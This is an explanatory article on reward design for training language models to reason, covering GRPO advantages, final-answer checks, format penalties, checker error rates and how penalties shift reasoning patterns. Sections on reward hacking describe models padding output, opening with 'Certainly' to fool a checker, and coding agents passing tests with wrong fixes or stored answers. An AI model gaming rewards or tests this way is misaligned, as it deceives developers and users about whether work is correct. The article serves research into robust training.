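# Final-answer rewards and intermediate penalties in training language models to reason

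## How rewards train a language model to reason

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have relied on this method to improve how language models work through problems in mathematics, programming and science. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. The score usually comes from a program that checks the model's answer, and developers disagree about whether to score anything besides the answer.

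### Base models and responses

Training a model to reason starts from a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It has not been trained to follow instructions or to reason. It generates text by drawing a token from the predicted probabilities, appending it and repeating. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the text answers a question. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

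Before reinforcement learning, many developers fine-tune the base model on worked examples so that it answers in a usable form. Others skip this step, as DeepSeek did with its R1-Zero model.

A response is one complete attempt sampled from the model. It consists of a chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working towards its answer, and the final answer. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The response lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and puts 77 in a box. The list and the running total are the chain of thought, and 77 is the final answer. Because each token is drawn at random, the same model may produce a quite different response on a second attempt, and training depends on that variation. The model may leave out a prime, make a mistake in the addition, or reach 77 by another route.

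### Sample, score, update

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the training loop. The trainer picks a batch of questions, the model writes a group of responses to each one, and a checker scores every response. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than the others in its group, and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. The loop then repeats with fresh responses from the updated model, because the update calculation assumes that the responses came from the current model or one very close to it.

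For the prime-number question, the checker can be a few lines of code that extract the boxed answer and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests.

Training never shows the model a better solution, so the update can only shift probability among outputs the model has written itself. Verma writes, "RL amplifies successes. It cannot manufacture them." Lambert is more cautious. He thinks the idea that such training draws out abilities the base model already has fits light training better than the very large runs at the frontier.

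### The group-relative advantage

The most widely discussed recipe for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of response i, with reward r_i, is

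A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group.

Take four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct response lies 0.75 above it and each incorrect one lies 0.25 below. The squares of those distances are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625. They add up to 0.75, a quarter of that is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. The pattern is the same.)

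| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that response, and a negative one lowers it. With a single reward for the whole response, every token gets the same advantage, so training discourages good steps in responses that end wrongly and reinforces mistakes in responses that end correctly. These errors should partly average out over many samples, since good steps appear more often in correct responses, but they do not average out within any single group.

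To restrain the update, GRPO also clips the objective, so that moving a token's probability far in one update gains little, and penalizes the model for drifting from a saved reference copy. This penalty applies to every response, whatever rules the designer has written.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G responses to a question are correct, the update for that question is a direction (towards the correct responses and away from the incorrect ones) multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it is largest when half the responses are correct.

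A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, on the grounds that it gives too much weight to questions where nearly all the responses agree. Without the division, the multiplier becomes the square of the standard deviation. For a group of 16 with a single correct response, GRPO applies about half the multiplier it would apply to an even split, while Dr. GRPO applies about a quarter. Lambert points out that a question the model solves once in 16 attempts may be especially worth learning from, and Dr. GRPO gives such questions less weight.

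### When every response scores the same

If all four responses to the prime-number question are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0. The numerator and denominator of the advantage formula are then both zero, and trainers treat the advantages as zero. The same happens if all four are right. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the group, however good or bad the reasoning was.

Unanimous groups are common when the model rarely or almost always solves a question. If the model has probability p of solving a question, Bay and Yearick give the chance that a group of G answers is unanimous as p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question the model solves half the time, a group of four is unanimous one time in eight. For a question it solves 5% of the time, a group of four is unanimous 81% of the time, and even a group of 16 is unanimous 44% of the time. The figures are the same for a question it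 solves 95% of the time.

Verma describes how, as the model improves, it answers more questions correctly every time while still failing the hardest ones every time, so fewer questions get a mixture of right and wrong responses. The average reward levels off, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the model has learned all it can. One remedy is to discard the groups of responses that are all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that samples more questions than it needs and keeps only those with mixed responses, so that every question in the batch contributes to training. This keeps the batch full, but generating the discarded responses still takes computing time.

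The other remedy is to change the reward so that two wrong responses can receive different rewards. The rewards in a group then differ, and training can update the model again. Verma recommends partial credit for this reason, but warns that a reward with more possible values also gives the model more ways to earn it without solving the problem.

### Three kinds of signal

One flawed response to the prime-number question leaves out 2 and lists the other seven primes, which add up to 75. It then makes an addition error and puts 77, the correct answer, in the box. Three kinds of reward signal score this response differently.

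A final-answer reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A response that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning earns 1, the same as a flawless one. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) formalize this as a reward that is zero at every token except the last, where the whole response receives a single number. This signal is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it carries very little information about a chain of thought that may run to thousands of tokens.

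An intermediate penalty is a deduction triggered by a fixed, hand-written rule about something in the response other than whether its final answer is correct. A designer might subtract 0.2 when the chain of thought switches language, passes a word limit, repeats itself or uses a forbidden tool. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 when the response breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the total reward is c − 0.2v. Because the rule ignores the mathematics, a response that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning still earns 1 if it is short and in English, while a sound solution with a paragraph of Chinese in the middle earns 0.8.

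Designers often write the same rule as a bonus, for example by adding 0.2 to the reward of every response that follows the rule instead of subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every response that breaks it. This makes every reward in a group 0.2 higher than it would be under the penalty, and subtracting the group's mean removes the difference. A "format reward" is therefore equivalent to an intermediate penalty.

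A step score, which papers call a process reward, is a number assigned to each step of the reasoning. The flawed response might get one low score for the incomplete list and another for the bad addition, even though its answer is correct. The scores can come from a model trained on labelled steps (Lambert describes labels of −1, 0 and 1 for wrong, neutral and right), from a general-purpose language model acting as judge, or from an estimate of progress. To estimate progress, the trainer stops the response partway, samples several continuations from that point and counts how many end correctly. Pan and colleagues stress that correctness and progress are different. A valid step may not help reach the right answer, and a response may still be likely to reach it after a faulty step.

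Step scores also enter the update differently. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO in which the trainer normalises the step rewards and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. Two tokens in the same response can then have different advantages, which never happens with a final-answer reward. However, a person or program has to judge each step, and can judge it wrongly.

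The field's terms blur these distinctions, especially "rule-based". Pan and colleagues use it for both answer matching and format checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight and calls the sum rule-based, although its introduction says the signal depends solely on the correctness of final answers. A claim that "rule-based rewards work" could therefore refer to the answer check, the extra rules or both. The term "outcome reward model" can also mislead, because it usually means a trained network that predicts whether an answer is correct, and such a network can make mistakes that a direct comparison with the known answer cannot.

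### Hacking, patterns and pass@k

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. If a rule rewards a model for placing its reasoning between two markers, the model can fill the space with padding. A model can also raise its score from a trained scorer by writing text that only looks like careful work. Pan and colleagues list forms that researchers have reported, including meaningless repetition, steps too short to contain any reasoning, and correct answers reached through faulty logic. DeepSeek-AI did not use trained reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. An exact answer check leaves less room for hacking, but a model can still earn the full reward with a lucky guess.

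A reasoning pattern is a recognisable way of working on a problem, such as checking each step, enumerating cases or backtracking. One response to the prime-number question might test every number below 20 for divisors, another might recite the primes from memory, and a third might add them up twice in different orders. If all three end at 77, they receive the same final-answer reward. Any shift between patterns during training must therefore come from differences in how often they succeed, or from another term in the reward.

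Researchers often measure what a model can do by reporting pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose one model always solves five of ten problems and never solves the other five. Its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. A second model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%, but the chance that all eight attempts at a problem fail is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so its expected pass@8 is about 94%. If training turned the second model into the first, a developer who looked only at pass@1 would report an improvement of 20 points and miss that the model could no longer solve half the problems.

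An answer check alone ignores whether a person can read the chain of thought, how long it runs, whether the logic holds and what the model did along the way. A designer who cares about any of these has a reason to add a rule or a scorer, and unanimous groups are another reason to do so. But Verma warns that a model may game such additions, and DeepSeek-AI leaves the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesizes that patterns prescribed by humans may keep a model from finding better ones.

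## Rewarding only the final answer

The simplest design rewards only a correct final answer. Two projects from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained strong models using this design or something close to it, and they provide much of the evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on what each project changed and on how reliably a short program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

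### From a response to a 1 or a 0

A response may run to thousands of tokens, so the model is prompted to put its answer in a box or between a pair of tags, and the checker extracts whatever it finds there. The checker then normalises that text, for instance by removing spaces and converting different typesetting commands for a fraction to a single one, and compares it with the reference answer. Some checkers require the strings to be identical. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a more lenient checker that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, then a comparison using algebra software. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

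Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the response has 0.50 in its box. The lenient checker gives a reward of 1 because the numbers are equal, but a strict string comparison gives 0 because the strings differ. If the response instead ends with "so the answer is one half" and no box, a checker that reads only boxed answers gives 0.

Only some questions suit this procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* leaves out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It includes 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, but a random guess on a four-option question earns the full reward a quarter of the time.

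For code, the accuracy of the reward depends on the tests that the checker runs. DeepSeek-AI collected more than 7,600 contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had a model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek-AI then threw out tests that known correct submissions failed, and kept only the remaining tests that caught known wrong submissions. A wrong program can still pass if it handles all the remaining inputs correctly.

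### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI built R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. The length limit doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

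On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with numerical answers, the share of correct responses rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several responses raised it to 86.7%. Both improved scores are well above the average human competitor's. The responses also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward included no term for either change.

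The gains also depended on the base model. When DeepSeek-AI tried the same approach on smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully and the longer responses tended to become repetitive. The large base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether the gains depended on such data, DeepSeek-AI trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before the first reasoning models. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Some improvement is therefore possible without copying reasoning from newer models, though the score was far below R1-Zero's.

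DeepSeek-AI skipped the worked examples because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns limit exploration. Penalties differ from worked examples, although people often cite the hypothesis against both. Thousands of worked solutions show a model how to reason, whereas a rule against switching languages removes one option and leaves the rest of the method open. The rule might still restrict exploration, but R1-Zero's success without worked examples is not evidence either way.

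R1-Zero also had a format reward, equal in weight to the accuracy reward, for enclosing its reasoning in the right tags. Suppose each is worth 1. Early in training, a group of four wrong responses might earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 because two of them lack the tags, and the update then makes the model more likely to use the tags. Once every response has them, the format reward is the same for all, so subtracting the group's mean removes it and the model trains on correctness alone. The paper's description of the reward as "solely" correctness-based is therefore roughly right for that part of the run but wrong for the start. It also leaves open whether the format reward was needed.

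### Open-Reasoner-Zero

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the bonus. They collected about 129,000 problems in mathematics and reasoning, dropped proofs and multiple-choice questions because their checker handled these badly, and gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise.

The model learned the format without a separate reward for it. The prompt describes the tags, states that a program will extract the answer, and opens the reasoning section for the model. With this help, the base model already produced well-formatted responses with high probability before training, and the proportion rose quickly in the first stage of training. It rose because a correct answer outside the tags is not extracted and earns 0, so the answer check still favours responses that put the answer in the right place.

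For comparison, Hu and colleagues used a model that DeepSeek-AI had trained with the R1-Zero recipe from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Benchmark | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 47.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.5% | 55.0% |

These results are close to a tie, although Hu and colleagues call their performance superior. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap there is about a third of a problem. Hu and colleagues also stress that they needed only a tenth of the training steps. Their run, which had no format reward, still sampled more responses in total, because each step used 8,192 responses against DeepSeek-AI's 512. Their main stage of 1,100 steps comes to about 9 million responses, while DeepSeek-AI's 10,000 or so steps come to a little over 5 million.

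The two runs differ in several other ways. Hu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO, trained on different data, applied no penalty for drifting from a reference copy, and spent the final 100 steps on the roughly 13,000 problems that were hardest for their model. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the scores. The comparison shows that a developer can reach this level without a format reward, but not whether adding one would have helped or hurt. Hu and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one ingredient at a time, but these covered the algorithm, the data and the sampling, not the reward.

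They nevertheless conclude that a simple answer check is "not only sufficient but optimal", because a minimal design "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". There is good evidence that the check is sufficient, but calling it optimal is a much stronger claim.

### Four arguments for a minimal reward

Supporters of minimal rewards make four arguments. Neither headline run tests any of them, because neither was compared with an otherwise identical run that included a penalty.

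One argument is that a hand-written rule reflects its designer's idea of good reasoning, so if that idea is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. DeepSeek-AI makes a similar point about worked examples: human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may learn to leave these out too. R1-Zero shows that a large model can learn to reason without such examples. Open-Reasoner-Zero removes a rule about tags, which has little to do with how to solve a problem, so it offers little evidence for or against this argument.

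The closest evidence is the finished DeepSeek-R1 model. Its training started from chains of thought that people had helped rewrite in a conversational style, and included a reward for keeping to one language. It scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) but lower on a Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). Because so much else changed between the two models, both comparisons are weak evidence about bias.

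The exploration argument applies even when the designer has good taste. A response that breaks a rule loses reward even if its method is promising, so the model may stop producing such responses before it has learned to make the method work. In both runs, reflective phrases became more prominent although they were not a factor in the reward, so a model can find useful habits under a minimal reward. Testing the argument would also require a run with the penalty, to see whether those habits still appear.

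Cost is a stronger argument against training a network to score steps than against using a hand-written penalty. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek-AI's assumed rental price, not counting the base model. None of that was spent on labelling steps or training a network to grade them, and cost was one of DeepSeek-AI's reasons for rejecting step scores. Counting the words in the wrong language takes very little compute compared with generating five million long responses. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty and may need several runs to get it right, an expense neither project measured.

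The last argument is that every extra term, such as a length bonus, gives the model another way to raise its reward without solving the problem. A minimal reward does leave fewer ways to exploit it, but the model can still exploit the checker's mistakes. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often checkers are wrong.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 model responses to questions from four mathematics datasets, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's. They used GPT-4o to label each answer as right or wrong, and confirmed on 1,000 examples that its labels closely matched human ones. They tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct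 answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. They can fail to recognise, for example, that 180 minutes is 3 hours. The checkers missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder questions, whose answers come in more varied forms.

Xin looked for the causes with a method that needs no labels. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is the checker's error. Xin ran 307,420 of these and related tests on four checkers, scoring each checker only on the kinds of answer it was designed to handle.

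| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek's earlier mathematics work | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Exact, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

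Math-Verify, the library that Hu and colleagues adopted, rejects a correct fraction followed by a full stop under either of its settings. The two settings disagree on half of all the pairs. These percentages do not measure how often models lose rewards, since real models add stray full stops less often than Xin's program did. *TinyV* (2025) examined the answers models actually give and found that wrong rejections were mainly caused by ordinary words in the model's answer or in the reference. Both results suggest that wrong rejections come more from untidy text than from difficult mathematics.

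A model could exploit a checker that accepts wrong answers, whereas a checker that rejects a correct answer only withholds a deserved reward. Xin found a clear case of wrong acceptance. The checker with the numerical tolerance rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, because an error of one was then within the tolerance of one part in ten thousand. AIME answers never exceed 999, so a developer who tested the checker only on AIME problems would not notice the error.

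### What wrong verdicts do to training

The two kinds of error have very different consequences. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where a perfect checker is easy to write, and then put specific faults into it.

Random errors by the checker slowed learning but barely changed the model's final performance. The same happened when the checker rejected every correct answer that used a certain typesetting mark. The model learned to avoid the mark, began to be rewarded for its correct answers, and caught up.

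Checkers that consistently accepted certain wrong answers did lasting damage. One accepted answers that were merely close, a tolerance like the one in Xin's audit but introduced deliberately. By about step 50 nearly every response earned the reward, so the responses in nearly every group received the same reward, and learning stalled below the level reached with a perfect checker. Another checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, and although its arithmetic stayed mostly correct, progress again stopped early. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model began writing Python code and making up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. A checker that almost never erred at first could still ruin the run, because the model learned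 to write responses that triggered the error.

So developers have good reason to tolerate wrong rejections if the alternative is wrong acceptances, but wrong rejections also do some harm. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with only rules checking its answers and once with a small language model rechecking every answer the rules rejected. Rechecking raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and added about a quarter to the training time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that using a strong model as the checker matters most when answers are hard to verify, and less for the numerical answers typical of competitions.

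Using a language model to check answers brings back the risk of reward hacking, which the minimal reward was supposed to avoid. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second-opinion model to judge answers better, its test scores improved, but checkers tuned this way were easier to hack during training. In a separate test, every checker that wrote out its reasoning before judging was easy to fool with junk such as empty characters or garbled text, while those that gave a direct verdict were much harder to fool. These results are in tension with *DeepSeek-R1*, which recommends language models as robust judges of short answers when a reference is available. Size may explain some of the difference, since DeepSeek-AI used its own, much larger V3 model as the judge, while Huang and colleagues' checkers had at most 7 billion parameters.

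### Tests that pass wrong code

Programming offers the clearest examples of models exploiting a final-answer reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write code changes that pass a project's tests without fixing the reported bug. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both could see part of the correct fix, which a model in training could not. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. These figures treat a bug as unfixed if the code behaves differently from the correct fix in any way. The rates are much lower if only the cases described in the bug report count.

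Those models were told to cheat, but Rajan also examined public collections of coding agents' work that had passed the tests and so qualified as training data. Language models reviewed samples of this work and judged 6.9% of the solutions in one collection to be wrong fixes, 5.4% in a second and 2.3% in a third. Some were incomplete repairs, and others worked only for the test. One of these skipped the exact entry in a nested data structure that the test examined, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. Tests can also reject correct solutions, and Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this in at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks.

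In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how much harm such rewards do once a model trains on them. The study made a controlled comparison, which the two headline projects lack, though it varied the tests rather than a penalty. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five repetitions. One copy was rewarded using the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a separate set of about a hundred per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

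The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the undeserved passes went to code that was actually wrong. Yet on new problems, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weak tests, and the analysis rules out an average gap of more than about 0.75 points. The wrong programs also did not become more common during training. The untrained model was already writing them, and the weak tests kept rewarding them.

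Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs. None of the wrong programs in the largest group that Zhang examined showed signs of deliberate special-casing. Rajan's sample did contain stored answers, which came from agents working on full software projects. Egashira and colleagues also used small models, but theirs learned to exploit a faulty checker within 50 steps when the fault was easy to trigger. The size of the damage seems to depend on whether the model can find a wrong answer that passes reliably and is easier to produce than a right one.

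## How a penalty changes which reasoning a model learns

Without a controlled comparison, we can use a simple mathematical model of training to predict how large a penalty must be before a worse method of reasoning earns more reward than a better one. Depending on how trainers normalise rewards, a penalty close to zero can be enough.

### Choosing between reasoning patterns

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, split a response into two steps. The language model first picks a reasoning pattern r, with probability π(r), and then gives an answer that is correct with probability p(r). They assume that training changes π(r) but not p(r), so the model can increase its average final-answer reward only by picking the more successful patterns more often.

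They also work out where training should end. If the trainer penalises drift from a reference copy with strength κ, the best attainable probability of pattern r is proportional to

π_ref(r) × exp(p(r)/κ)

where π_ref(r) is its probability in the reference copy. A typical κ is 0.001. If one pattern succeeds 5 percentage points more often than another, the exponential favours it by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. At the optimum the model uses the most successful pattern practically every time, even if the reference copy seldom did.

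Chen and colleagues compared models before and after training on three kinds of task. In Easy Countdown, the model adds and subtracts numbers from a list to reach a target, such as making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. In Long Arithmetic, it evaluates a long expression with nested parentheses. They trained a half-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps on Easy Countdown and for 2,600 steps on Long Arithmetic. For the third kind, hard problems based on the MATH collection of competition questions, they compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a public version already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

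For most tasks, a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, read sample responses, described the recurring reasoning patterns, and sorted the other responses by pattern. In Countdown, one pattern is to start with the largest numbers and adjust with the smaller ones, and another is to look for a pair that gives the target directly. For Long Arithmetic, Chen and colleagues instead counted lines of working. To estimate p(r), they cut off responses that the model had written before training and let each model finish them. They assumed that the opening had already determined the pattern.

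In every task, training moved responses towards the patterns that succeeded most often. In Countdown, the most accurate pattern replaced much of a less accurate one. In Long Arithmetic, the model shifted heavily towards solutions of one or two lines, which were the most accurate, although the reward did not depend on length.

The evidence that p(r) stays fixed is weaker. Chen and colleagues call it "mostly" stable in their summary but only "sometimes" stable in their results, with Countdown the clearest case. Both models continue from the same opening, so the test also could not detect whether the trained model had learned to start a method better. Each MATH task consists of 32 variants of a single problem, so the geometry result concerns one question about the third side of a triangle. A fixed p(r) is a reasonable approximation for working out the effect of a penalty, but these experiments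 do not show that it holds in general.

### Fast and slow selection

Training can take very different amounts of time to reach the best pattern. In the simplified model, the upward push on a pattern is

π(r) × (p(r) − average success rate)

so a pattern gains if it beats the model's current average, and it gains faster if the model already uses it often.

Selection is fast when only the best pattern has a success rate above the model's average, because only that pattern then becomes more common. Selection can be slow when the second-best pattern is also above average. If the second-best is common and the best is rare, the second-best grows faster at first, and the best then has to catch up. Chen and colleagues prove that the best pattern eventually becomes dominant, but their upper bound on the time this takes may grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer.

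Both courses appeared in Long Arithmetic when training started from models fine-tuned on different sets of worked examples. The proofs treat the model as a table of probabilities and omit the penalty for drift, so they explain why some runs stall but do not predict how many steps a real network needs.

### When a penalty reverses the choice

Now add an intermediate penalty. A rule deducts λ from the reward, and a response that uses pattern r breaks the rule with probability v(r). The average reward for the pattern falls from p(r) to p(r) − λv(r), and training selects for this lower figure. Pattern A therefore loses to pattern B when

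p_A − λv_A < p_B − λv_B

which rearranges to

λ(v_A − v_B) > p_A − p_B.

Suppose pattern A succeeds 80% of the time and always breaks the rule, while pattern B succeeds 65% of the time and never breaks it. A's average reward is 0.80 − λ and B's is 0.65, so B earns more when λ is above 0.15, even though it is less accurate. If λ is 0.2, A earns 0.60 on average. As the model moves from A to B, its accuracy falls by 15 points while its average reward rises by 0.05, so a developer who watched only the total reward would see an improvement.

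The penalty needed for B to win depends on how much more often A breaks the rule. If A breaks it half the time and B a fifth of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.5. If both break it equally often, no penalty can make B win, and if B breaks it more often, the penalty favours A. On this account, banning a habit unrelated to the method of solution is fairly safe, but banning one that the best method needs is dangerous, even if the habit looks useless to the designer.

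The model may also be able to use A without breaking the rule. If it sometimes does, and those attempts succeed 78% of the time, they earn an average reward of 0.78, which is more than either B or A with the violation. The penalty then lowers accuracy by 2 points instead of 15. But training can reinforce this version of A only if the model produces it.

A penalty below the threshold can still do harm by slowing selection, which is the exploration argument for minimal rewards. Suppose the model uses A 10% of the time, B 60% of the time, and a third pattern the other 30%, and the third pattern succeeds only 20% of the time. The model's average success rate is 0.53, so the push on A is 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.53), or 0.027. If A always breaks a rule with a penalty of 0.1, A's average reward drops to 0.70 and the model's to 0.52, so the push on A falls by a third to 0.018. The push on B rises slightly,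 from 0.072 to 0.078. A is still the best pattern, but it now takes longer to overtake B, and a training run of fixed length may end before it does.

### What normalisation does to a small penalty

These calculations assume that a penalty of 0.05 has a quarter of the effect of a penalty of 0.2. That is often false in GRPO, because the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

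Suppose a model gives four correct responses, one of which breaks a rule with a penalty of 0.2. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.087. Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the three compliant responses an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73. With a penalty of 0.01, the distances and the standard deviation are both 20 times smaller, so the advantages don't change. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 also produce the same advantages, so in a group of otherwise compliant, correct responses, one that breaks a minor rule gets the same advantage as a wrong answer would.

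The penalty has a milder effect when the group also contains wrong answers, because they account for most of the spread.

| Rewards | Correct, follows the rule | Correct, breaks the rule | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.58 | −1.73 | none |
| 1, 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.73 | 0.24 | −1.70 |
| 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.21 | 0.77 | −0.99 |

The threshold of 0.15 no longer holds once rewards are normalised within each group. If a group contains one response from pattern A and one from pattern B, normalisation always gives +1 to the higher reward and −1 to the lower, however small the gap. A gets +1 only when it is right and B is wrong, which happens 0.80 × 0.35 = 28% of the time. It gets −1 in the other 72% of groups, including all those in which both are right. A's average advantage is therefore −0.44, so even a penalty of 0.001 trains the model towards B, the less accurate pattern.

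With two responses from each pattern, the result has the same direction but is weaker, at about −0.11. With eight from each, only about one group in 190 is unanimous, so a tiny penalty hardly matters. Large groups therefore reduce the problem on questions of medium difficulty, but they help much less on easy questions, where even groups of 16 are often entirely correct.

Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, a report on language models that one researcher built alone, proves a more general condition for a length rule. Suppose a share P of the group is correct, and a share q of those correct responses is short enough to escape a deduction of λ. The long correct responses get a negative advantage exactly when

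P > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q)).

If half the correct responses are short and the deduction for long ones is 0.5, a long correct response gets a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the responses are correct, or at least 11 out of 16. A deduction of 0.2 raises that threshold to 89%, or at least 15 out of 16. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets the penalty so that a correct response of average length keeps a non-negative advantage, but notes that this can still fail when every response is correct. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all the responses are correct and their rewards differ, at least one correct response must get a negative advantage.

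Vollmer saw a decline that fits the proof. In the first 40 steps of one run, the score on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose from 35.9% to 43.9%. By step 78, many groups had passed the two-thirds mark and the score had fallen to 34.3%. Vollmer's fix sets any negative advantage of a correct response to zero but keeps the reward for short correct responses. Vollmer did not repeat that run with the fix, so the evidence that the negative advantages caused the decline rests mostly on timing.

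Another remedy is to normalise the rewards for correctness and rule-following separately. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that when two responses can each earn up to two points, totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all give the same pair of advantages. Its method multiplies each separately normalised reward by its weight, adds the results and then normalises the sums over the whole batch. In an all-correct group, a rule with a weight of 0.2 then has a fifth of the influence it would have with a weight of 1. But rare violations still get large penalties. If one response in 16 breaks the rule, its normalised score for rule-following is −3.9 before weighting.

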